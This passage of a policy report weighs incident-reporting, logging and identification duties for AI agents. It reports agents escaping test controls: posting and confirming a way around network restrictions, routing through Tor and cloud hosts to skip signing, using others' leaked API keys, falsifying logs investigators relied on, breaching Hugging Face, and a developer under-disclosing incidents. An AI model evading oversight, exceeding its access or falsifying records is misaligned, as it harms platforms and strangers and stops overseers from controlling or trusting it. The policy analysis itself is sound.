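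Such a duty would be easy to draft, since the GDPR already requires a company that processes data for a customer to tell that customer about a breach. The notice could be short. Services Australia needed the time of the access, the network addresses the agent had used and a description of the weakness it had found. A wiki owner might need only a statement that the posts came from an AI company's agents and an address to write to.

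### Developer or operator

In the three OpenAI cases the developer was also the operator, so it was clear who should report. But if Dana's agent wiped a stranger's repository, Dana would probably learn of it first, and the vendor might not notice anything unusual in its model calls.

AI companies' contracts already put most of the responsibility on users. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently make users the owners of what the tool produces and responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Anthropic's consumer terms say that users rely on the service's "actions", which include manipulating software, at their own risk, and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Cursor and Replit require users to cover certain claims or losses.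 Treude thinks this makes sense for a closely supervised assistant, but less clearly for an agent that carries out long tasks alone.

These terms divide responsibility between the company and its user, but a stranger whose repository has disappeared cannot learn from them whom to contact. The state laws do not help the stranger either. They apply to frontier developers, so neither Dana's shop nor a bank running thousands of ordinary agents has to report under them.

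A sensible division would be for operators to report damage they know their agents caused, and for developers to report what happens in their own tests and any problem that recurs across customers. The operators' duty would need a threshold, because otherwise programmers would have to file a report whenever their agent broke a colleague's build.

### Twenty countries without frontier developers

Australia's difficulty with OpenAI was partly jurisdictional, because the company and its records were in the United States. Schwab and colleagues studied what governments in a similar position have done by mapping rules relevant to general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Their figures are as of 30 July 2026.

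Most of these governments have written something on the subject, and sixteen address at least three of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and almost none place a binding duty on the model's developer. No jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

The reporting duties mostly come from older regimes, so they fall on the companies those regimes already covered, such as platforms, purchasers and supervised firms. A company harmed by a foreign developer's agent may therefore have to report the incident even if the developer does not.

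Schwab and colleagues also cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither law requires reports of near misses or has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. These gaps weaken one of the best arguments for putting the duty on developers. OpenAI could have connected the activity on DseWiki with that on the other small sites, but these laws would not have required it to report the pattern.

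### Proposals in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 3 September 2026, focuses on operators' records. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give the standards agency NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. These would cover checking what agents do and keeping both tamper-proof logs of their actions and a "continuous, machine-readable inventory" of every agent an organisation runs.

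Tamper-proof logs would have been useful at OpenAI, where agents falsified part of the record that investigators later relied on. An inventory would help an operator check whether an agent was its own when a platform asked. But the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and the pressure to adopt them would fall mainly on companies bidding for federal contracts. Sabin describes the bill as meant to help companies identify agents on their own networks, and mentions no requirement that they warn anyone else.

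Three weeks later, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed that the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In an earlier letter to AI companies, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the four had compared public safety documents to nutrition labels and urged the companies to disclose new developments in security and user safety. Public disclosure helps researchers and customers compare models, but it is a poor substitute for direct notice, because the owner of a 20-year-old hobby site is unlikely to check an AI company's safety reports for mentions of the site.

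### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the case on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions.

In the complaint's introduction, the state argues that OpenAI's monitoring was poor because, by its own statement, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it days later. (OpenAI's technical report gives its own staff more credit for making the connection.) The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about every incident it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

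OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). That gap is worrying, though some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or stayed within OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's spokesperson described the company's response since July as extensive and transparent, and said California's suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

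The state's complaint is about what OpenAI told the public and investigators. Neither of these points about notice is an accusation that OpenAI failed to warn an affected platform in time.

### When the developer does not notice or does not tell

The main objection to this view, which the lawsuit illustrates, is that a developer can report only what it has noticed, and may choose not to report it. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. If reporting had depended on OpenAI alone, the authorities would have learned about it later.

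Reporting laws can discourage monitoring. If the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report than one that monitors them well. The Institute for Law & AI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence for five years.

Supporters of this view can point to audits as a check on developers' reporting. Besides the Illinois law, a House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Comparing a developer's internal security records with its reports to regulators would be a good way for an auditor to catch concealment. Incidents the developer missed would be much harder to find. OpenAI,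 for example, had billions of past runs to search. An annual audit would also come too late for a platform that needs to cancel a stolen token immediately.

Penalties could encourage disclosure if they were large enough. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher, because a court might instead count each person OpenAI misled as a violation. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

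Large penalties for the incident itself may discourage a company from admitting to it. The institute suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report a safety problem can receive protection from sanctions. A legislature could combine protection for prompt reports with heavy fines for hiding incidents, but enforcing those fines would require some way to discover hidden incidents.

Reports from platforms could help a regulator check developers' reports. Suppose RubyGems sent the regulator the times of the suspicious uploads, the accounts involved and their network addresses, without knowing who was responsible. If these details matched nothing in the developers' reports, the regulator could ask the developers to search their records for those addresses. If a developer reported an attack on a site that had not complained, the regulator could warn the site's owner.

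Under SB 53, members of the public can already report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, though the high threshold also applies to them. In Europe, a platform's report under NIS2 goes to a national response team or regulator, while the developer's goes to the AI Office, so the two bodies would have to compare the reports they receive.

Matching would also require platforms to keep their own records long enough. A log kept for only seven days, like GitHub's Git events, would have expired before OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, and 11 weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

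## The case against general logging and identification duties

A platform's staff cannot tell in advance which agents' records an investigator will need, so to keep one harmful agent's records for 11 weeks, the platform has to keep every other agent's too. Opponents of general duties object that most agents only do harmless things such as reading a page or booking a ticket, and that logging or identifying all of them would burden many people to solve a few cases.

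So far the dispute has mostly concerned crawlers, because technical standards and bills have addressed them first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, opposes parts of Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing automated requests (EFF, 2026). It also joined a group of 18 civil-society organisations in asking New York's governor to veto the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2026.

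That bill counts AI agents as crawlers, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*. An agent visiting a news site would have to disclose the company behind it and every possible use of the content. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day for each violation, and the bill does not expressly exempt non-profits. It was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-October.

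### An agent's errands are its user's errands

Suppose Dana also uses an agent for private matters, and in one week it compares fertility clinics and looks up a divorce lawyer's fees. If she had visited those sites herself without logging in, she would have been an unnamed visitor to each. If every site had to record an agent ID that stayed the same across sites, anyone who combined the logs could piece together what the agent had looked up for her that week.

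This objection is weaker against logging on a platform where Dana has an account. GitHub already knows that someone pushed code with her token at 14:03, and a note that her agent did it reveals little more. The objection is strongest against long-lasting identifiers and rules that make vendors store prompts. Chan and colleagues' IDs would last for only one session, which helps, though one session could cover both the clinics and the lawyer.

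EU law already reflects part of this concern. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A 2000 EU directive contained the same ban. The EU Court of Justice applied it in 2012, when it held that a court could not order the social network Netlog to filter every user's uploads for pirated works. In 2019, the Court of Justice allowed an order requiring Facebook to remove copies of a particular post that a court had found defamatory.

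A government therefore could not require GitHub to inspect every push for signs of a rogue agent, though a court could probably order it to look for one agent's known traces. Article 8 does not clearly forbid a duty to store logs without reviewing them. The Court's rulings on data retention are more relevant to that kind of duty.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court annulled a directive that required telecom companies to keep records of everyone's calls, messages and locations for six months to two years. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about private life and that the directive covered people with no connection to any crime. The Court applied the same reasoning to national laws in 2016 and has since set out several exceptions. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament,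 describes most of the rules below.

| Data | What a law may require | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | General retention for a limited time | National security only |
| Traffic and location data for selected people, places or periods | Targeted retention | Serious crime |
| IP addresses from which people connect | General retention for a limited time | Serious crime, or ordinary offences if strict separation of the data protects private life |
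| Account holders' names and contact details | General retention | Any crime |
| Data a provider already holds | A "quick freeze" order to preserve it | Serious crime |

Most of these cases concerned telecom companies, but in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court also ruled out general retention of personal data by hosting services. A law that made every European host keep a year of activity logs so that police could trace agents would therefore probably fail. Limiting the logs to agents might not help, because using an agent is not a sign of crime. A know-your-customer rule would have a better chance, since the Court allows general retention of account holders' names. The logging rules under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, are instead meant to help a company protect its own systems.

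### Weak evidence and a stalled proposal

Opponents also say that governments have never shown that mass retention works. Mildebrath and González Vidal largely support this claim. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police could not provide reliable figures on how often retained data had decided a case. The first academic study of the effect on crime, published in 2026, covered 11 member states from 2000 to 2019. It found that crime began to fall at least a year after a retention law took effect, apparently because people felt watched and not because police arrested more offenders.

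That result doesn't carry over well to agents, because the operator of a malfunctioning agent doesn't intend any harm that surveillance could deter. Surveillance that changes what criminals do may also change what law-abiding people are willing to read or write.

The EU has not replaced the annulled directive. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Commission had neither made a proposal nor published its impact assessment, and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain. The EU's data protection authorities support common rules in principle, but they warned that a duty on everyone who handles data could amount to mass surveillance, and a logging rule for all platforms carries the same risk.

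Germany's government has its own bill, which would make internet access providers keep IP addresses for three months. This could help trace an agent running on a home laptop. The bill was still before the Bundestag on 16 November, when the German Pirate Party's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged members to reject it.

### Proving that one is not an agent

A site that wants to keep out agents without an ID has to test every visitor, including people. Mozilla's *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era* criticises one such test, in which a visitor's device proves to the site that its hardware and software are "trusted". Mozilla objects that this would let a few makers of devices and operating systems decide which software can open a web page. Google proposed a version called Web Environment Integrity in 2023 and dropped it the same year.

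Cloudflare thinks the line between bots and humans is fading. It sees no meaningful difference between a person booking concert tickets and an assistant booking them for that person, and thinks both need anonymity. It proposes that visitors prove "behavior without proving identity", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*.

A rule about agents can lead to identity checks for people if it penalises platforms for letting unlabelled agents in, because a cautious platform will then check everyone. Human visitors need not do anything if the law instead penalises operators for failing to label their agents. The harm from identity checks would be greatest on sites like DseWiki, where people could edit without an account, and smaller at a bank, whose customers have already identified themselves.

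In the United States, opponents can also cite the First Amendment. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Several state courts have since protected anonymous writers online. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court required a politician to produce substantial evidence of defamation before learning who had criticised him on a website.

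New York's crawler bill requires much less. A publisher could obtain a subpoena to identify a suspected violator without filing a lawsuit, and Martinez and colleagues see no limit on how the publisher could use the name. The bill prohibits only crawling that burdens the site or causes it economic harm, so EFF overstates its reach in saying it would make all unidentified crawling of news sites illegal. EFF's objection to the subpoenas is sounder, since a publisher could get a name without evidence that anyone broke the law.

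The constitutional argument applies only to governments, so GitHub can still require a name in its terms of service. Courts have also upheld some identification laws, as the Supreme Court did in 2025 with a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. A duty to name the operator of an agent that publishes political posts would raise much the same problem as Ohio's leaflet law, but a duty to name whoever rents a server would be easier to defend, because renting a server isn't in itself speech.

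### Who gets to refuse an agent

Sites that can reliably identify every bot can also refuse any bot they dislike. EFF accepts that overloaded sites need protection but fears that sites would use signatures to shut out competitors, dissidents and anyone who has not paid. Researchers, archivists and small companies would lose access to pages that any person can read.

A rule requiring automated tools to carry honest labels would have exposed some people whose work depends on leaving their tools unlabelled. EFF gives two examples. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. Its crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that reporters could see what shoppers saw. If they had identified themselves as crawlers, Amazon could have blocked them or shown them different results. In the other example, Facebook shut down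 the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation on the platform.

Anyone can create and publish a key under Web Bot Auth, so no single company controls who can issue identities. Whoever decides which keys to accept holds the power. Few small sites will maintain their own list of accepted keys, so many will rely on the company that filters their traffic. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signing each request but objects to Cloudflare acting as arbiter, a role that also protects its business. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, raises a similar concern about Cloudflare's plan to approve the agents it trusts.

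This argument is serious when agents read public pages, but less so when they change them. A wiki's owner has to decide who may edit anyway, and refusing edits from a stranger's agent does not close off the web to researchers. Sites can already block visitors by network address or require a login, so signatures just make exclusion easier and more precise.

EFF would rather have sites target harmful behaviour than anonymity. This might have worked on DseWiki, where agents made 13,000 edits in a week, or about 77 an hour. A limit on edits from each address would have slowed them, unless they had spread the edits over many addresses. Such a limit would not have helped at the Medicare portal, where the agent left within about an hour and needed few requests to cause a diplomatic problem.

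### Volunteer sites and small hosts

Some compliance work takes almost as long for a small platform as for a large one. Someone has to read the rule, configure the logs and answer requests for them. If this took 40 hours a year, it would be negligible for GitHub but a full working week for the teacher who set up the chemistry wiki.

The Internet Archive (2026), a non-profit digital library that runs its own crawlers, opposes mandatory identification even though it says aggressive AI crawlers strain its servers and Wikipedia's. This makes its objection harder to dismiss than one from a company that only wants to collect data. It also points out that New York's bill would not help Wikipedia, because the bill protects only news sites.

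Large companies have also made a version of the cost argument. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that, in the EU debate on data retention, Microsoft suggested that small and medium-sized firms might need exemptions, and telecom associations asked for compensation. Without an exemption, small sites would probably pay a larger company to comply for them, which would increase the power of firms such as Cloudflare.

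Exempting small platforms from these duties makes sense for sites that agents merely act on. Most of the sites that OpenAI's agents reached in 2026 would be exempt, but little would be lost because their owners had no staff to use the logs. A size threshold would work poorly for companies that rent out servers, as the US Commerce Department concluded in its cloud proposal, because operators could move to an exempt host.

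### Narrower duties

Supporters of logging and identification can offer other concessions besides a size threshold. The table shows how far each would meet the four objections.

| Concession | Privacy | Identity checks for people | Gatekeepers | Small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous identifiers | Mostly, if they differ between sites | Partly | No | No |
| Short retention, with freezing on request | Mostly | No | No | Slightly |
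| Size thresholds | Only on exempt sites | Only on exempt sites | No | Yes |
| Duties only for high-stakes actions | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |

**Pseudonymous identifiers.** *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes a credential that shows a site that a bot belongs to an approved group, such as bots whose operators have promised to behave well, without revealing which bot it is or who runs it. According to the draft, this leaves the site with less precise ways to deal with one badly behaved member. If identifiers also differed between sites, nobody could use them to reconstruct Dana's week, but a vendor could no longer recognise one malfunctioning agent from several sites' complaints. China's split-knowledge design keeps the operator traceable but requires trusting the state. In each case, someone still has to decide who qualifies for a credential.

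Figures from 2011 suggest that a retention limit of a few months would cover most police work. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, about 70% of the retained data was at most three months old when police first asked for it, and about 90% was at most six months old. Those were mainly investigations of people, and three months could be tight for agents. In the Medicare case, if Services Australia had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the relevant entries about a week after OpenAI's email arrived, and before it first asked OpenAI for details.

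A quick freeze would have solved that problem, because the agency could have preserved the entries as soon as it read the email. American law already lets the authorities require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a provider in another to preserve or produce evidence. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, thinks these powers and the data companies keep for business reasons are enough.

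But a platform cannot freeze records it has already deleted, and GitHub keeps Git events for only seven days. A modest minimum retention period, such as 90 days for records that a platform already creates, would make freezing far more useful without requiring the platform to collect anything new. In the EU, even this minimum would have to comply with the Court's limits on retention by hosts.

Another option in the European debate is the login trap, in which the platform responds to a complaint by recording the suspect's IP address at their next login. The platform doesn't need to store a history of past logins. This could have worked on the GitHub account behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, though the address might have led only to a rented server. It would not have worked on DseWiki if the agents edited without logging in.

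**High-stakes actions.** A legislature could require detailed logs or a verified operator only for high-stakes actions, such as deleting a repository or making a large payment. Ordinary reading and editing would stay anonymous. This is the most promising compromise, since it leaves most people and most small sites alone. As with IDs, though, it isn't always clear beforehand which actions are high-stakes. Such a rule would plausibly have covered the use of stolen credentials at Hugging Face, but not the wiki edits or the blog post about Shambaugh.

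The gatekeeper argument is the hardest to answer, because even if the rule covered only high-stakes actions, platforms could ask for the same identifiers elsewhere and turn away anyone without one. A law could bar large platforms from refusing access to public pages merely because a visitor is unidentified, while letting them limit visitors who overload the site. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would make platforms justify some refusals to the Federal Trade Commission, but it protects only agents authorised by a platform's own users, so it would not help an archivist's crawler.

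## Would identity rules reach the agents that cause harm?

Even a duty limited to high-stakes actions works only if the platform can tell that an agent is acting and the agents that cause harm carry the required identifier. Researchers have measured how well outsiders can recognise agents, but no one has measured compliance because no general rule of this kind is in force. The evidence on compliance therefore comes from the 2026 incidents and older identity rules.

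### Counting signatures on GitHub

Coding agents are easiest to count on GitHub because many of them sign their work. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that five agents had opened by 1 August 2025.

Some signatures are easier to remove than others. Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. Claude Code uses the developer's account, and Li and colleagues could recognise it only by a line it adds to the text. If a developer deletes that line, the work counts as a person's. Ghaleb searched 6,618 pull requests that the dataset labelled as human and found explicit signs of an AI tool in 334 (5%).

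The count also depends on where researchers look. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' own accounts, phrases in commit messages, tags in authors' names, and configuration files. It found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. A count based on pull requests would have missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters found through commits.

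A stricter standard of proof lowers the number of pull requests attributed to agents. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) started with 4.56 million pull requests that looked like agents' work and kept 2.83 million. They excluded nearly all the rest because the only evidence of an agent was the name of a branch (a separate line of work in a repository), which any user can choose.

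None of these studies can measure how much agent work leaves no trace. One project allows a direct comparison because its members know that agents wrote everything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes the project's repository of machine-checkable mathematics. Only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28.4%) carry an agent's account name or co-author line. The agents at first ran on developers' own computers and used the Git credentials stored there, much as Dana's agent uses hers. The team set up separate identities only later, though nobody was trying to hide the agents. The figure reflects one team's habits, so it can't be used to correct the GitHub-wide counts.

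### Recognising an unsigned agent

An agent's style may identify it even without a signature. Ghaleb removed the identifying markers from pull requests and trained a classifier that separated agents' from people's with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of agents found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the test used equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people, and agents are a minority on most projects, so the score would probably be lower there.

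Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, repeated the exercise at a realistic ratio. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, removed the agents' signatures, and tested detectors on projects left out of the training data. Agents had signed 5.9% of the test commits. In 10,000 such commits, the most precise detector would flag about 880, of which roughly 290 would be agents' work and 590 people's. It would miss another 300 by agents. Some of the 590 counted as people's may be agents' work that nobody signed, so the detector may be somewhat more accurate than this.

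The detectors relied mostly on how much the agent had written. The typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working on the same projects. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the detectors identified Claude Code's only slightly better than chance. A user could therefore avoid much of this detection by asking the agent for short messages and small changes. The detectors also work poorly on new agents, finding at most 2.4% of Claude Code's commits when it was left out of the training data.

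GitHub could probably detect agents better than outside researchers can, because it also sees tokens, network addresses and timing. But if it demanded ID whenever a detector of this quality raised a flag, it would challenge two people for every agent.

### Agents on the web

There is little evidence on how widely signed requests have been adopted. PPC Land named Vercel, Shopify and Visa among the companies that had implemented Web Bot Auth by October 2025. A 2026 Cloudflare scan of the 200,000 most visited domains found that 78% had a robots.txt file, the usual place for telling bots where not to go, but only 4% used it to state preferences about AI (webhosting.today, 2026). These figures describe websites, and no public figure seems to exist for the share of agents' requests that carry a signature.

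Companies also dispute who sent unlabelled requests. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of crawling sites in disguise. Cloudflare had set up new websites and told all bots to keep out, but Perplexity's service could still describe the pages when asked about them. Cloudflare said that some of the visits came from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, at addresses Perplexity did not list as its own. Perplexity replied that its assistant fetched pages when users asked, which it did not regard as crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. A small site, which sees far less traffic than Cloudflare, would find it even harder to prove whose agent had visited.

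Behaviour inside the browser is better evidence. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each button, and when the agents typed key by key, they left less than ten milliseconds between keys. A classifier trained on this kind of behaviour distinguished the agents from the students, and from each other, almost perfectly.

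The classifier's F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task missing from the training data. Adding details of the browser and computer raised it to at least 0.93, but many of those details reflected the particular machines in the experiment, so the improvement may not carry over to other sites. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race, because developers can make agents type and scroll more like people.

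Cloudflare's free bot controls did much worse. They fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Wang and colleagues report that four of the other six do not take part in Web Bot Auth.

### How volunteers traced agents to 14 websites

The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DseWiki could easily tell that the posting was automated. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, reports that people had edited the wiki about 20 times in the previous decade, while the agents left roughly 18,000 posts on it and related sites. Linking the posts to OpenAI took other clues. The agents called themselves OpenAI agents, and network addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, a day before the edits stopped.

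Within hours of the researchers publishing their data, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, had given the data to his own AI agent and told the agent to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases, Axios reports. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the activity remains unconfirmed. For most of the new sites, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell which company had run the agents.

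Their method can therefore link agents' posts across different sites, but often can't identify the legal person behind them. It also depends on public records. DseWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, even on pages later deleted, but outsiders have no comparable record to search for a private repository or a rented server. Publishing the clues also makes them less reliable, because anyone can now give an agent a similar name to make it look like one of OpenAI's.

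### Which harmful agents would carry an ID

Suppose a law required every agent to present an ID. Dana has no reason to hide her coding agent, so she would comply if the software did it for her, but otherwise she might never get round to it. Compliance by people like her would depend largely on software makers' choices. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A duty on the makers of agent software would therefore reach most honest operators, though not all. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes developers who work hard to remove signatures, including one who set up a program to delete Codex's labels automatically.

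An agent that exceeds its instructions is a harder case, because the operator may comply while the agent does not. The ID stays on a request only if the agent cannot tamper with the signing software and all its traffic has to pass through that software. The DseWiki agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it. One of them posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. They also used Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address, and addresses belonging to AWS and DigitalOcean. Requests sent by these routes would not have carried a signature added at OpenAI's own gateway.

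Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have a similar weakness when an agent uses someone else's credentials. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, describes agents that searched the web for exposed API keys and used them to pull figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. Verified identities would have led the site's staff to the people who had left their keys exposed.

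Some agents identify themselves and break the rules anyway. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that sites had asked them not to visit, according to TollBit figures reported by PPC Land. The ID at least gives the site someone to complain to when this happens.

Criminals would use someone else's ID, or omit the ID and have the agent pose as a person. They can also get around a model provider's checks on its customers by using a stolen account, buying access from a reseller who sends many people's requests through one account, or running an open model on their own hardware. The table shows what each measure would probably find.

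| Source of the harm | Agent ID | KYC | Tracing after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest operator whose agent errs | The operator's vendor, if the software attaches the ID by default | The operator, whose real name is usually on the account anyway | The operator's account, if the vendor still has the log |
| Agent that exceeds its instructions | The operator or vendor, until the agent finds a route that skips the signing software | The operator, or an innocent stranger if the agent borrowed credentials | The operator, if the vendor also searches its own test runs |
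| Criminal with a stolen account | Nothing, or the account's real owner | The account's real owner | The stolen account, which the vendor can close |
| Criminal with resold model access | Nothing, or the reseller | The reseller; perhaps the criminal, through the server's host | The reseller's account, and the criminal only if the reseller keeps records |
| Criminal with a self-hosted open model | Nothing | Whoever rented the server, if the host checked and the papers were genuine | Nothing from a vendor, because there isn't one |

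Tracing does best overall because it works without the agent's cooperation, provided a planted code reaches the model intact. In the two rows where a vendor's log leads to a stolen or resold account, the vendor could still cut off access to the model, which may matter more to a victim than learning the operator's name.

Three of the four 2026 cases belong in the second row. So does the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post, if its anonymous operator was telling the truth about not ordering it. In these cases, the value of an ID depends on how well the operator controls the agent's network access, and that control failed at OpenAI.

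But nobody knows how much of the total harm falls in each row. Criminals try to avoid detection, and an honest operator may resolve an accident with a private apology, so the public cases probably overstate the share of agents that exceed their instructions.

### What happened to earlier identity rules

Many governments require identification to buy a SIM card. This gives police a name to start from when a suspect has used their own phone. Criminals responded by using stolen identities, foreign cards and cards that other people were paid to register. Mexico began a national register of mobile users in 2009 and scrapped it about three years later, after phone extortion had continued and copies of the data had reportedly gone on sale.

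Owners of domain names have long had to supply contact details. Many gave false ones or paid a proxy service to put its own name in the public record. Since 2018, European privacy law has led most registrars to hide personal details. Investigators found the earlier public records useful, sometimes even when the details were false. If a fraudster registered fifty domains with the same invented email address, for example, investigators could link them. A lasting agent ID could link a repeat offender's visits in the same way.

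From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. Abusive comments fell only slightly, and some users switched to foreign sites. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one Korean internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because the government could not show much benefit.

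Agents would probably make identity rules easier to evade than SIM card registration was. A person who buys a registered card has to find a seller, while software can test thousands of leaked keys in an afternoon. The threat of punishment also deters less when the agent finds the key without being told to.

In another respect, these precedents may understate how well identity rules would work for agents. Governments wrote the older rules with deliberate wrongdoers in mind. But agents, unlike phones, sometimes cause harm by mistake, and their operators often have no wish to hide. The record of SIM registration is therefore a fair guide to the three criminal rows of the table, but a poor guide to what would happen if Dana's agent wiped a stranger's repository.

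## Do mandatory reports lead to action?

A platform that cannot tell whose agent broke into its systems can still report the break-in, but the report helps only if someone acts on it. No law requiring platforms to report agents' actions has a track record, so the evidence must come from older reporting duties. US banks report suspicious transactions, online services report child sexual abuse material, and companies of all kinds warn people whose data they have lost.

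### Bank reports: many filed, few followed up

A US bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report when it spots a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database investigators can search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. The difference between the two totals is too large to be explained by the different dates.

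Law enforcement rarely contacts a bank about a report it has filed. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 of its member banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports. At the banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of reports led to one.

That figure understates how much investigators use the reports, since they can read them in the database without calling the bank. The best evidence comes from *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO surveyed a representative sample of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72% had used bank reports in an investigation between 2015 and 2018, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points.

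The reports seem to help existing cases more often than they start new ones. According to FinCEN, only 11.7% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal division opened in 2025 began with a bank filing, but 88.6% had at least one filing about the main suspect. The second figure doesn't show that the filings made any difference, because it includes routine reports of large cash transactions, which a bank could file simply because the suspect runs a restaurant.

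Nobody knows how many reports contributed to a conviction. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no complete government-wide data on the outcomes of these investigations. The Justice Department task force that was building a shared database closed in July 2025. In FinCEN's 2025 survey of its users, 90% of respondents said the data helped them find new leads, but GAO found that only 2% to 10% of users answered the surveys from 2018 to 2022.

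The costs are easier to see. A later Bank Policy Institute survey, described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each report, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The institute lobbies for banks, so it has an interest in a high number. GAO's study of 11 banks found that the three smallest spent about 2% of their operating expenses on complying with the whole law, while the three largest spent less than 1%.

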